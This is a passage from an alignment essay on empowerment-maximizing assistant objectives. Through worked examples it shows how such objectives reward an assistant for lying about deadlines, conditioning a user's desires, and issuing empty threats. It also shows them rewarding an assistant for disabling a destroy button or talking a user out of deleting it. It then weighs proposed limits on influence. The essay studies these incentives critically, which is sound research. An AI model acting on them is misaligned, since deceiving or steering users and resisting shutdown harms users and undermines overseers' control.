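The Lunar Lander copilot built by Du and colleagues is some early evidence of resistance to commitment. Its reward included both a bonus for landing successfully and a weighted measure of the spread of final positions. Landing reduces that spread because a craft on the ground has few places left to go. The researchers tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 on the spread and got the best results at 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot hovered, tended to override the player, and could prevent landing altogether.

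A commenter on Cannell's essay cited this as evidence that empowerment is not safe to maximize. Cannell answered that the researchers only needed to set the weight correctly, and that the game was too short to be a fair test. A real pilot with limited fuel would crash if she hovered too long, but could live for years after a safe landing, so maximizing her empowerment over a longer period would mean landing.

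The point about time has some experimental support. Cannell's essay describes another simulated helper, which blocked an agent's way into a tunnel because the agent would have had fewer options inside. When the helper planned further ahead, it got out of the way, and the agent could reach a large reward at the end of the tunnel.

But planning further ahead helps only if the commitment eventually leads to more options. Commenters also mention a tourist who takes a submarine trip and an environmentalist tied to a tree in protest. Cannell argues that many such choices trade one kind of power for another. For example, the tourist gets a good story to tell. But he accepts that eating an expensive meal alone at home does sacrifice long-term power for short-term pleasure.

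The low weight is less reassuring because it worked by letting the bonus for landing dominate, and that bonus came from the designers' knowledge that players wanted to land. At the best weight, players agreed less that the copilot "often overrode useful controls" than with the ordinary copilot (4.5 against 5.35 on a seven-point scale), though the difference was not significant. Measuring capacity can clearly help people as one part of an objective, but making it the main part can lead to problems like the hovering.

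The copilot resisted by taking over the controls, and it could not talk to the player. The experiment is therefore evidence that the objective can lead an assistant to oppose a person's commitment, but not that the assistant will learn to do so by persuasion.

### Keeping people undecided

Effective empowerment gives the assistant another motive to steer Mara, even if no choice affects tomorrow's options. Once sound advice has made her almost certain to choose bookkeeping, her effective empowerment is 0.24 bits. If the assistant then raises enough doubts to make her equally likely to choose any of the four courses, her effective empowerment rises to 2 bits. The assistant would get the same reward by persuading her to draw lots, since an observer would still learn 2 bits from seeing her click.

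This motive arises if the probabilities describe Mara's own wavering. If they instead describe a population in which a quarter of the people are firmly set on each of four courses, the score is already 2 bits, and making anyone less certain would not raise it. The objective is much safer in that case, but an assistant that learns about one person from her behaviour is more likely to be measuring her wavering.

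Indecision can also reduce effective empowerment later, since someone who never finishes a course may miss out on jobs. The assistant therefore gains most from a person's doubt when the options are about equally useful, as hobbies often are.

### Changing behaviour without changing goals

Goal-attainment power is better protected against steering. Heitzig and Potham avoid estimating anyone's actual goal, so the assistant's model has no variable for the goal Mara has now, and the assistant cannot plan to change it. Playing music for weeks whenever bookkeeping came up might make her want bookkeeping, but the model would predict no benefit from doing so.

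The protection covers plans but not side effects, and it depends on the model describing her correctly. If the music makes her click on bookkeeping more often, a model without a variable for her current goal might learn that she clicks on it even when she wants pottery. The assistant could then plan around that supposed habit.

But how she pursues a given goal can change in response to what the assistant has already done. The pottery deadline shows how this can give the assistant a motive to lie.

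Suppose the list contains ten goals: the eight short courses and the two pottery groups. Without interference, Mara always acts on her goal. Her power today is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The assistant forecasts her behaviour by averaging evenly over the ten goals, which gives an 80 per cent chance that she waits. It then considers telling her, falsely, that the pottery deadline has moved to next week. If she wants pottery, she has a 90 per cent chance of believing this and missing the real deadline.

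The lie reduces her power today to log₂ (8 + 2 × 0.1²), or 3.00 bits, because she is unlikely to get into pottery if she wants to. But it raises her chance of waiting to 98 per cent, and her expected power tomorrow from 2.6 to 2.96 bits. With a discount factor of 0.9, tomorrow's gain is 0.324 bits, slightly more than today's loss of 0.318 bits.

That is almost a tie under a simple average, but Heitzig and Potham's long-term objective gives extra weight to moments when people have little power, such as the day after Mara signs up for pottery. With ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, and counting only today and tomorrow, the objective rises from 1.84 to 2.04 bits if the assistant lies. So the assistant has a reason to lie even though the measure counts the harm to Mara's pursuit of pottery.

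Heitzig and Potham give some grounds for expecting milder behaviour. Their assistant would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order, both because the person might have made a mistake and because waiting preserves her power to decide. It would eventually obey, since otherwise she could not attain her goal. In their example, where the person errs 10 per cent of the time and discounts each step by 0.99, the assistant acts after the order and one confirmation. But this calculation assumes that the assistant gives no weight to later power, whereas the false deadline is worthwhile because the assistant does give it weight.

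The same reasoning applies if Mara wants to get rid of the assistant. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. It would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose the power they gain from its help if it were destroyed. They treat the chance that someone presses each button as fixed. An assistant that could affect that chance by talking would have a motive to do so. Suppose Mara has 3 bits with the assistant and 2 without it. Reducing the chance that she deletes it from 50 to 10 per cent would be worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.36 bits.

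### Manipulating what people expect of one another

Heitzig and Potham hypothesize, without a formal analysis, that the assistant might give people false beliefs about one another. One of the two situations where they say this could happen is a coordination problem, like that of Mara and the neighbour, who each enrolled in pottery because of a lie about the other.

The other is a social dilemma, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each person would rather not. Suppose ten potters share a kiln that breaks if they stop cleaning it, and each would prefer to leave the cleaning to the others. The assistant tells them all that the group will exclude anyone who doesn't clean, though nobody would enforce this. They all clean, the kiln works, and nobody discovers that the threat was false because nobody tests it.

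If a working kiln gives each potter 2 bits of power and a broken one leaves each with 1, the lie increases their combined power, P, by 1 bit. The potters benefit, but the assistant is governing them by a rule they never agreed to, and it has to keep them from finding out.

When only present capacity counts, channel capacity gives the assistant no comparable reason to tell the lie, because it doesn't depend on what people believe. Goal-attainment power includes people's expectations so that the measure reflects how misunderstandings hold them back. An assistant can use the same measure to find misunderstandings that would help them.

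### Weighting goals by how likely they are

Because the assistant is indifferent to Mara's actual goals, it may work as hard to help her attain goals she will never have as those she has now. To address this, Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course, in which the assistant gradually learns which goals are likely and the measure uses an average weighted by those probabilities instead of a plain sum.

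This brings back the motive to make wants cheap to satisfy. Suppose Mara has a 90 per cent chance of getting into bookkeeping if she wants it, but only a 30 per cent chance of getting into pottery, which is popular. At first she is equally likely to want either. The assistant can talk her round until the chances are 90 per cent for bookkeeping and 10 per cent for pottery. With ζ = 2:

- before: log₂ (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = log₂ 0.45 = −1.15 bits
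- after: log₂ (0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1 × 0.3²) = log₂ 0.738 = −0.44 bits

The assistant gains about 0.71 bits without making either course easier to get into. To gain as much by helping her, it would have to raise her chance of a pottery place from 30 to about 82 per cent, and changing what she wants by talking to her will often be easier. With the unweighted sum, the assistant would have gained nothing by changing what she wants.

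A designer could fix the weights at the start of each plan so that the assistant could not benefit from changing them. But if the weights never changed, the assistant would go on serving goals that Mara had since given up, like the system that keeps Bob a believer because he started as one. If the designer updates the weights, an assistant that foresees the updates can plan to influence them. Making the objective depend more on what a person actually wants therefore weakens the protection that comes from the assistant's indifference to wants.

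### People the assistant does not serve

In the cases so far, the assistant has a reason to steer the person it serves, or everyone whose power it counts. Bystanders can be worse off, because an assistant that maximizes one person's capacity gives no weight to anyone else's.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested this in small simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The assistant could move boxes that blocked people's way and, in one condition, freeze the bystander for three steps. The researchers trained some assistants to maximize the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row below covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

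| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered, goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant did harm by doing nothing. A box trapped the bystander in a corner that the user had no need to visit, and the assistant left the box where it was. In another layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

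The results favour empowerment over goal inference, especially when the assistant could freeze people. The researchers suggest this is because an assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment calculation assumed the bystander would move at random, so the assistant already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them.

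The experiment could not show whether such an assistant would also steer bystanders, because the user and the bystander followed fixed rules, so the assistant could not change their goals or how they pursued them. The formula suggests that the assistant would have a motive to steer people if it could predict their choices. Suppose one pottery place is left, and a neighbour has an 80 per cent chance of applying for it before Mara can. If the neighbour applies, Mara has three courses to choose from; otherwise she has four. Persuading the neighbour to the point where that chance fell to 20 per cent would raise the assistant's reward by 0.6 × (2 − 1.58), or about 0.25 bits. An assistant that assumed the neighbour would act at random would see no such benefit, but it would also be worse at predicting the neighbour.

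The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user attained fewer goals as a result.

That remedy works against boxes and freezing because they reduce what a bystander's actions can achieve. It might not work against persuasion. The neighbour can still apply or not, so channel capacity for that choice stays at 1 bit. Effective empowerment doesn't change either if persuasion cuts the neighbour's chance of applying from 80 to 20 per cent, because both chances give 0.72 bits. The assistant could talk the neighbour out of applying, and the sum of the two scores would show only Mara's gain.

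## Look for reasons the objective gives against steering

An assistant might lose more than it gains by steering Mara. Defenders of capacity-based objectives can point to several harmful effects of manipulating people. If those effects lower the assistant's score, it might avoid manipulation even without a separate rule against it.

The implanted desire is a good test because it does little visible damage. The assistant has played music Mara loves whenever bookkeeping came up, and she now wants to study it. She believes nothing false, feels no pressure and can still click on any course. Suppose, as before, that bookkeeping would leave her with 3 bits of choice among jobs and any other course with 1. If the music changes her choice, the assistant gains 2 bits tomorrow, or 1.8 bits with a discount factor of 0.9. The objective gives it a reason to hold back only if the music also causes a larger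 loss.

### Manipulated people use their options badly

The simplest argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Manipulation makes people worse at using their options.
- The score falls when people use their options badly.
- So an assistant that maximizes the score has a reason not to manipulate them.

The second premise is false for channel capacity and unreliable for effective empowerment, since neither measure fell when the assistant swapped two descriptions. Goal-attainment power did fall, so it fits the argument best.

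Under that measure, the assistant often has a reason not to create false beliefs. If Mara has finished bookkeeping and the assistant misleads her about where to apply for two of the eight jobs, her power falls from 3 bits to log₂ 6, or 2.58. The assistant can also have a reason not to send messages that muddle her thinking. Heitzig and Potham suggest that β, the number that sets how strongly a person favours better actions, could vary with the situation. The assistant would then have an incentive to bring about situations in which people reason well. With β = 2, Mara has a 71 per cent chance of picking the course she wants from four, and her power is 1.02 bits. If weeks of alarming messages reduced β to 1, that chance would fall to 48 per cent and her power to −0.15 bits, which gives the assistant a substantial reason not to frighten or exhaust her.

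But some false beliefs help people. Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* describes a teacher who falsely tells a student that she is good at philosophy, hoping to make her work harder and do better. If the lie raised her chance of mastering each of four difficult subjects from 50 to 60 per cent, her goal-attainment power would rise by 0.53 bits.

The argument fails completely if the assistant changes only Mara's goal. She now pursues bookkeeping as competently as she would have pursued pottery, so the assistant loses nothing that would offset its gain of 1.8 bits. Real conditioning may usually have side effects. It might make her slower to notice that a course was wrong for her, or easier for the next advertiser to influence. But the assistant chooses its methods, so a penalty for side effects gives it a reason to find methods with fewer of them.

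Heitzig and Potham also suggest making the assistant plan as if it might break down, or even start working to reduce people's power. It would then have a reason not to let Mara become dependent on it, and so a reason to avoid months of flattery. This gives it no reason to avoid the music, because she would go on wanting bookkeeping without further help from the assistant.

### Counting the ability to reason

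The empowerment measure may be counting the wrong outcomes. People can change their own minds as well as the world, by checking a claim, weighing it against others and reconsidering what they want. If the measure counted those abilities and manipulation damaged them, the assistant would have a reason not to manipulate people.

An assistant that maximizes empowerment would have some reason to help people reason better, even if its objective didn't value reasoning for its own sake, because reasoning helps with almost any goal. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to give people useful information and teach them skills, though they haven't analysed this formally. But if the objective is to value reasoning for its own sake, somebody has to decide how much weight to give it.

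If empowerment is measured by channel capacity, trivial thoughts could count for far more than the rest of a person's mental state. Mara can silently think of any whole number from 1 to 1,000, which gives her about 10 bits of control over her mental state. Her choice among four courses adds only 2 bits. A designer would have to specify which thoughts matter, since the formula provides no way to decide.

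With goal-attainment power, the weights come from the list of goals. Suppose tonight's list contains the four courses and several goals about reasoning, such as "work out whether I would enjoy the course", and the music makes all the reasoning goals unattainable. If there are nine reasoning goals, Mara's power tonight falls from log₂ 13 to log₂ 4, a loss of 1.70 bits. The assistant still plays the music, because doing so gains 1.8 bits tomorrow. If there are ten, the loss is 1.81 bits and the assistant doesn't play it. So whether the assistant conditions her can depend on whether someone listed one of those goals as one item or two.

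Heitzig and Potham note how hard it is to compile a list of fundamental capabilities, and they try to avoid needing one by using a measure that depends on the structure of the world rather than on what things mean to people. Adding special goals about reasoning would give up that advantage.

Even an agreed list of reasoning goals might not protect Mara, because the assistant could leave her ability to reason intact while deciding how she uses it. Take the goal of working out whether she would enjoy bookkeeping. Goal-attainment power measures whether she could do this if she wanted to, and she still could. The music has only made her less likely to want to, so every reasoning goal remains attainable and her power doesn't fall, however many of them are on the list. Many clever people use their reasoning to defend whatever they already want, so an assistant that supplied Mara's wants would not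 need to impair her reasoning.

### Trust and being able to plan

People can do more with an assistant whose behaviour they can predict. If manipulation makes people stop trusting an assistant, and trust raises their capacity, the assistant has a reason to be honest with them.

Heitzig and Potham offer a proof that their assistant, if it fully maximizes its objective, does at least as well, and usually better, by committing at the start to what it would have done anyway. This would make its behaviour predictable in that one respect. They assume that the assistant can bind itself to any plan and that it deals with one perfectly rational person, who gives some probability to every action the assistant has not ruled out and whose goals don't concern whether it commits.

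Suppose the assistant would enrol Mara in any course she named in a text message, but she doesn't know this and thinks it just as likely to ignore her. She queues at the college instead, which gets her the course she wants 70 per cent of the time, so her goal-attainment power is log₂ (4 × 0.7²), or 0.97 bits. If the assistant commits to enrolling her in whatever she names, she sends the text and her power is 2 bits. The assistant's plan is the same in both cases, so the extra 1.03 bits come from her knowing about it. An assistant that maximizes channel capacity doesn't model what she expects, so it has no reason to commit.

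The result seems to need a further condition. The proof compares matching situations one at a time and shows that a better-informed person has at least as much power in each. But being better informed may also lead her into different situations. In the earlier pottery deadline example, signing up left Mara with a choice of two groups tomorrow, and waiting left her with eight short courses. Suppose she mistakenly believes that the assistant will put her in the wrong pottery group. If she wants pottery, she tries for a standby place through the teacher instead, which works only 10% of the time.

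Her doubt then has the same effect as the false deadline did. With the same settings, the long-term objective is 2.04 bits if the assistant leaves her in doubt and 1.84 if it commits. This is because once she trusts it, she signs up for pottery more often and has fewer options tomorrow. The problem disappears if the assistant gives no weight to later power.

Even where the result holds, it gives the assistant a reason only to be believed about its future behaviour, which is much narrower than a reason to be honest. An assistant that commits to enrolling Mara in whatever she names could still give her inaccurate course descriptions or influence her to want bookkeeping. A full account of its plans would mention the music, but Heitzig and Potham accept that a complicated plan would generally be impossible to communicate in full. They imagine an assistant with a few buttons, each of which commits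 it to one plan, and it would choose the plans that together best cover the person's possible goals. What it disclosed would also depend on the score.

Trust gives the assistant something to lose if Mara finds out. Suppose she would then lose the 1.03 bits that trust is worth on each of the next ten days. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is a loss of about 6 bits, so the assistant does better without the music only when the chance of discovery is above about 30 per cent. But it could also protect her trust by hiding the music's purpose, which would keep the 1.8 bits as well.

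### What an AI might learn from protecting its own goals

A more ambitious argument starts from the AI's own situation:

1. A capable AI will have to stop others from tampering with its goals.
2. To do that, it will have to learn what tampering is.
3. It can extend what it learns about itself to people.
4. So an AI that aims to empower people will know how to avoid tampering with their goals.

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, tentatively reads an argument like this into Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which does contain parts of it. Cannell expects an AI to use its model of itself as a template for modelling other minds. Cannell also sets aside some problems in defining empowerment, such as how to measure it for an agent whose output wire someone might unplug, because any powerful AI will probably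 have to solve them anyway.

Byrnes answers that an AI's reason for protecting its goals is too different from ours. An AI that wants paperclips will resist manipulation in a trivial sense, because there would be fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. People, unlike that AI, are still discovering what they want, and when they object to manipulation they are expressing a preference about how that discovery should go, though the preference is hard to define.

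Mara may not know whether she would rather make pots or keep accounts. The paperclip maker's test for tampering is whether a goal has changed. If she came to value bookkeeping for its own sake, the music would count as tampering under that test, but so would a trial lesson in which she found that she loved the work. A rule based on the test would protect her from the assistant, but it would also stop her from learning about herself.

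Cannell, who makes the boldest case for empowerment, rejects this reading of the essay in the comments on Byrnes's post, saying that the problems the essay set aside were technical ones about the definition of empowerment. Cannell also doesn't claim that empowerment rules out manipulation. Cannell writes that empowerment "is not the absence of being manipulated", and that manipulating people could sometimes be the best way to maximize their long-term potential. Cannell sees this as a trade-off that any approach to alignment will face, as parents do with their children.

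Another commenter offers a version that doesn't rely on an AI with one fixed goal. A general intelligence solves problems by breaking them into smaller ones. If the parts working on these kept overwriting one another's goals, the intelligence would never get anything done. Any general intelligence must therefore contain some workable form of non-manipulation, which we might be able to copy. A different commenter observes that someone trying to buy food will set a reminder but won't consider making himself vomit to get hungrier and buy more.

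Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts, and compares planning to looking at a large painting, where you focus on one corner but interpret it in light of the rest. The first commenter replies that people get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Either way, the analogy gives the assistant little reason to leave Mara's goals alone. The parts of a mind don't overwrite one another's goals because doing so would harm the larger plan, but a change in the larger plan may rewrite those goals. If the larger plan is to maximize Mara's capacity, her wish for pottery looks like a subgoal that the assistant has good reason to replace.

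We also need a reason to think that an assistant that recognizes tampering would avoid it. An assistant could know that the music was tampering with what Mara wants and still gain 1.8 bits by playing it.

### Reasons that lapse

Suppose one of these arguments did work, and the music reduced Mara's empowerment by 2 bits through lost trust or damaged reasoning. The assistant would not play it, because the gain would be only 1.8 bits. If eight more jobs then opened up for bookkeepers, the gain would rise to 2.7 bits and the assistant would start playing the music, even though nothing about Mara or the music had changed.

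In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds the same weakness in one of John Stuart Mill's arguments against coercing people for their own good. Mill argued that such coercion usually does more harm than good, partly because people know their own circumstances best. But a consistent utilitarian, Dworkin writes, can object to the coercion only when it fails to maximize the good, and sometimes it succeeds. For example, making someone wear a seat belt may be a lesser evil than letting him drive without one.

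Dworkin also finds an argument in Mill that doesn't depend on consequences. On this argument, the ability to choose is valuable even when a person chooses badly, and coercing him for his own good denies his standing as an independent agent. Defenders of empowerment similarly value the ability to choose, whatever the person chooses. But under a capacity-based objective, that ability is a quantity to maximize, which can mean giving up some of Mara's independence tonight for more options tomorrow. On Mill's argument, treating her that way is objectionable even if she gains those options.

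The assistant's reason for leaving Mara alone matters because she needs to know what it will do next week, and she can't predict that if the reason changes with the job market. On the evenings when it does leave her alone, the reason perhaps doesn't matter.

### Manipulation for a person's own good

Perhaps a reason not to manipulate someone can acceptably lapse if it does so only when manipulation would benefit them. Many people would excuse some everyday deceptions, such as one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, where a physician tells a woman that her husband died instantly when in fact he died a ghastly death. Mill made exceptions too. Dworkin notes that Mill thought people's judgement of their own interests deserves less deference when they try to make an irrevocable decision about the distant future. A year of pottery might be a very minor example, although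 it would more readily justify a second look at the decision than a lie.

Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, counts manipulation for a person's own good as paternalism and asks by whose standard the person is mistaken. In one case, a physician gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it, on the grounds that society thinks the patient's religious beliefs are wrong. In another, Mr R., paralysed a few days earlier, asks the doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years before, he had told his wife that his family mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse the request on the grounds that Mr R. isn't thinking in terms of the values he has long lived by.

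Ben-Moshe argues that the intern's kind of paternalism is easier to justify, because it appeals to what the patient himself really values, or would value if he thought more coherently or imagined his future more fully. By that test, paternalism is usually harder to justify when it comes from an assistant that maximizes capacity, because the assistant goes by the number of bits whether or not Mara cares about having more options. Some people care about having options above almost everything else, but an assistant that ignores what people value can't identify them.

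Ben-Moshe also distinguishes a standard that a person could accept by deliberating from one that she could accept only through "nonrational conversion". If Mara would change her mind on hearing about the eight jobs, the assistant can tell her about them. The music is most useful to the assistant when she has heard about the jobs, thought them over and still wants pottery.

Cannell is more optimistic in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, accepting that an AI might eventually want to change people's minds but arguing that such changes would probably be in their long-term interest, since power serves nearly every long-term goal. That is plausible for changes such as a better memory, but much less plausible for Mara losing her wish to spend a year on pottery, because that wish is part of what she would use her power for.

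Heitzig and Potham question whether manipulation is undesirable when it raises people's total power, and their doubt is more reasonable than it may seem. Their measure covers a wide range of goals that a person might turn out to have, whereas a doctor who deceives a patient usually has one outcome in mind. It also gives extra weight to whoever has the least power, so the assistant could not easily take away one person's choices to benefit the rest. The ten potters who clean their kiln because of an empty threat do get a working kiln, and anyone who would rather let it break than lie to them should be able to explain why to them.

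But if the measure doesn't count what manipulation damages, total power can rise even when someone has lost something important. The measure doesn't count what the music did to Mara, so a rise in total power can't settle whether the assistant wronged her. Heitzig and Potham also warn that errors in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of how people behave, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach. An assistant with such a model might overestimate the benefit of a lie and tell one that helped nobody.

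### Altering a desire and blocking it

Is it worse for an assistant to keep Mara out of pottery by changing what she wants than by closing the course? In *Two Ways to Frustrate a Desire*, Birks and Douglas (2017) compare two ways of stopping a man called Andrew from drinking a cup of tea. Beata, who thinks caffeine is bad for him, either pours the tea into a plant pot or sprays a chemical that removes his desire for it as he lifts the cup. Birks and Douglas suspect that many people would find the spray worse in one respect. They compare the spray to operating on someone without consent, and pouring the tea away to locking him in a room.

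Altering a desire isn't always worse than blocking it, however. If someone correctly tells Andrew that tea is bad for his health and he stops wanting it, they haven't done anything objectionable. The best answer Birks and Douglas find for why the spray is different is that it alters his desire without engaging him in autonomous thought. It interferes with how he thinks as well as what he does, whereas pouring away the tea interferes only with what he does. They reject two other explanations. The difference can't be that the spray bypasses his senses, because hypnosis works through them and seems just as bad. Nor can it be that he is unable to resist the spray, because a good reason may be irresistible too.

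They set aside cases in which someone adds a new desire, as the assistant did with bookkeeping. So suppose instead that the assistant plays music Mara hates whenever pottery comes up, until she no longer wants to do pottery. She starts the evening with 2 bits on every measure, and afterwards she is equally likely to choose any of the other three courses.

| How the assistant keeps her out of pottery | Loss of channel capacity | Loss of effective empowerment | Loss of goal-attainment power |
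|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the course | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Conditions her against it | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Gives her good reasons against it | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |

Channel capacity and goal-attainment power penalize closing the course but not the conditioning, so if Birks and Douglas are right, these measures favour the more intrusive method. Effective empowerment treats all three methods alike, including the one nobody would object to.

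Birks and Douglas end by weakening their principle. Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it for something worthwhile. Birks and Douglas extend this claim from action to thought, and tentatively limit their principle to desires that are not bad all things considered. The limited principle would give no reason to object more to a technique that dulls a smoker's craving than to a ban on cigarettes. They admit that someone applying this limit could misjudge which desires are bad.

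Mara's wish to do pottery is harmless, so the weaker principle still protects it. But an assistant that followed the principle would have to judge which of her desires are bad for her, and a capacity-based objective only lets it test whether acting on a desire leaves her with fewer options. By that test, her wish to spend a year on pottery counts as bad.

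## Add a limit on influence and see what it blocks

A capacity-based objective gives the assistant a reason to leave Mara's wants alone only while steering them would reduce her capacity overall. A designer who wants steadier protection can add a rule that limits the assistant's influence. We can test such a rule on three of the earlier cases. It should block the false rumour that the pottery teacher is leaving and the weeks of music that made Mara want bookkeeping, but allow the accurate reminder that a year of pottery would rule out eight short courses.

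### Penalize departures from the do-nothing baseline

The simplest limit penalizes the assistant for moving Mara away from the do-nothing baseline, which is what she would have wanted or chosen had the assistant not acted. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reports that the AI researcher Max Harms suggested a rule of this kind in 2024. Harms could not find a formal way to separate advice from manipulation, and proposed penalizing both as a stopgap.

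In the pottery deadline case, a message cuts the chance that Mara signs up from 70 to 10 per cent, which gains the assistant 1.08 bits. Suppose the assistant is penalized λ bits for each unit of change in that chance. The penalty for the message is then 0.6 × λ, so sending it stops being worthwhile once λ is above 1.08 / 0.6, or 1.8. That threshold is the discount factor times the difference in later capacity, 0.9 × 2. The size of the shift cancels out, so any λ above 1.8 deters both a slight nudge and a hard push.

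The threshold depends on the stakes. A designer could instead multiply the assistant's whole score by a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as Mara moves away from the baseline. The table shows how strong each kind of penalty must be to deter the message.

| What Mara gives up by signing up | Penalty per unit of change must exceed | Or multiplier must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits for one day | 1.8 | 0.69 |
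| 2 bits a day for ten days | 11.7 | 0.60 |
| 4 bits for one day, because the assistant has made her richer | 3.6 | 0.58 |

A multiplier of 0.55 would work in all three cases, whereas the right amount to subtract varies more than sixfold from case to case. But the designer would have to apply the multiplier to the whole score. If the designer multiplied only the gain over doing nothing, a lie that gained 1.08 bits would keep part of that gain and still score higher than silence.

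Neither version treats the rumour differently from the reminder, because the two shift Mara's choice by the same amount and bring the same gain. The penalty can also stop the assistant from giving her news she badly needs. Suppose the college has cancelled the pottery course but the website still lists it, and signing up would leave her with nothing to choose tomorrow. Telling her would cut her chance of signing up from 70 per cent to 0 and gain 0.9 × 0.7 × 3 = 1.89 bits, or 2.7 bits per unit of change. With a penalty of 2, the assistant would tell her and would not spread the rumour. If the designer had set the penalty above 3.6 to cover the case where Mara is richer, the assistant would let her sign up for the cancelled course.

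Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that the penalty should cover only final values, the things someone wants for their own sake, and not the plans that serve them. For example, when an accident closed the road on Harms's drive home, the news led Harms to take a detour but didn't change the wish to get home. Under this rule, an assistant may say that a shop is closed, but may not tell "intense stories about the suffering of pigs" that change how much the listener cares about pigs. Byrnes accepted that the objection may have been an overstatement.

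This allows the reminder and the news of the cancelled course, but it also allows the rumour. If Mara values making pots with a good teacher, a false report about the teacher changes her plan but not her values, so Harms's rule would need a separate rule of honesty. The music is the only one of the three influences it blocks, and only if her new wish for bookkeeping counts as a final value.

It can be hard to tell whether a wish is final or serves other ends. Harms points out that getting home itself served other ends, such as comfort, but treats it as final for the sake of the example. Mara's wish for pottery may likewise be partly a wish for quiet evenings. In the pig case, the rule would also prevent an assistant from helping people learn to care about animals, which many people think made them better. Harms concedes that the stopgap is bad for this sort of reason. Byrnes objects on more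 practical grounds that the distinction between plans and final values is too abstract to build into the kind of AI Byrnes studies, which learns roughly as a brain does.

The baseline also penalizes the assistant for protecting Mara from other people's influence. Suppose an advertiser would have talked her into an expensive gym membership. If the assistant blocks the advertisement, she wants something different from what she would have wanted had it done nothing, so it incurs a penalty. It could then reduce that penalty by talking her into the membership itself. The designer can shorten the comparison to what she would want if the assistant did nothing for the next minute, so that blocking tomorrow's advertisement incurs no penalty. But the baseline then resets every minute, and each new baseline includes the effects of whatever the assistant has already done to her.

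### Stop rewarding the assistant for changing her mind

A designer can also stop rewarding influence instead of penalizing it. The assistant then scores each option as though Mara's chance of signing up stayed at 70 per cent whichever option it chose. The rumour, the reminder and silence all total 2.44 bits, so the assistant gains nothing by influencing her. Researchers call such an objective path-specific because it leaves out gains that come through one path, here Mara's choice. It still counts other gains, such as those from unlocking a door.

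The limit removes the motive for manipulation without adding a reason against it. Spreading the rumour now scores the same as staying silent, so if the rumour raised the score slightly in some other way, the assistant would spread it. The limit also removes the reward for giving the reminder and for telling Mara about the eight jobs.

Byrnes thinks the approach fits our intuitions about manipulation well, but rejects it because it would hinder teaching. Nobody can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and plans how to clear up the confusion. Byrnes wants an AI to be like a "disagreeable nerd" who does this for people, especially on questions about the dangers of AI. Such planning aims to change what people believe, which will often change what they want.

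A commenter suggests fixing this by rewarding the assistant for getting people to understand the evidence, but not for what they then conclude. In Mara's case, the assistant would earn its reward if she could correctly say what each choice rules out, whichever course she picked. The reminder would earn the reward, the rumour would lose it, and the music would make no difference. This handles the three cases better than either penalty does.

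The difficulty is then deciding what belongs on the list of things she ought to understand. If the list includes the eight courses she would miss but leaves out what it is like to get good at something over a year, the assistant can teach honestly and still make her more likely to wait. Another commenter points out that a conspiracy theorist who earnestly wants you to see the truth behaves just like the disagreeable nerd, and can't tell which of the two he is. This commenter would give some weight to whether the listener wants to be taught, and to how much is at stake.

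A more cautious proposal in the same discussion would let an AI influence beliefs only on questions people ask it, and without regard to what the answers lead to later. If it thought a task was heading for a bad result, it could leave a note saying so, but it could not slant its answers to bring about a better one. The commenter who proposed this accepts that it would make the AI less useful. Mara seems to lose little, since she can ask what the pottery course would rule out, but people who don't know what to ask would lose more.

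### Compare with what she would conclude on reflection

The do-nothing baseline takes whatever Mara would have wanted as the standard, even if she would have come to want it by accident. Byrnes considers a more demanding standard, based on what she would conclude for herself with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. The assistant would be counselling her if it pushed her towards that conclusion and manipulating her if it pushed her away. This standard would allow the stories about pigs if she would come to care about pigs through her own thinking.

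The test correctly rules out the rumour and the music if Mara would settle on pottery. But it allows both if she would settle on bookkeeping, because it depends only on what she would settle on, not on how she gets there. Byrnes has other doubts. A person who thought for an unlimited time might go mad, and it isn't clear that most people would reach true beliefs. An assistant that served the imagined Mara might also refuse correction from the real one. And a designer would have to get the assistant to aim at the conclusions of someone who will never exist.

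It is easier to ask the real Mara afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* includes a rule of reflective endorsement, which lets the assistant follow a plan only if the person, by the preferences she holds at the end, is not too dissatisfied with how things went. This would block an assistant from flattering her into a course she came to regret. But successful conditioning would easily satisfy the rule. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person would be very happy, in hindsight, to have been brainwashed, so the judgement should come beforehand.

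One way around this is to consult many possible future selves. A commenter on Byrnes's post describes, with low confidence, an idea from the Alignment Research Center in which the AI takes an action only if the person's future selves, pooled across *all* the actions it could have taken, approve of that action on the whole. Suppose an advertisement would persuade anyone who saw it to want a world full of paperclips. The future self who saw it would approve, but the many who didn't see it can ask what the world would look like if they had, and would be horrified, so the AI doesn't show it.

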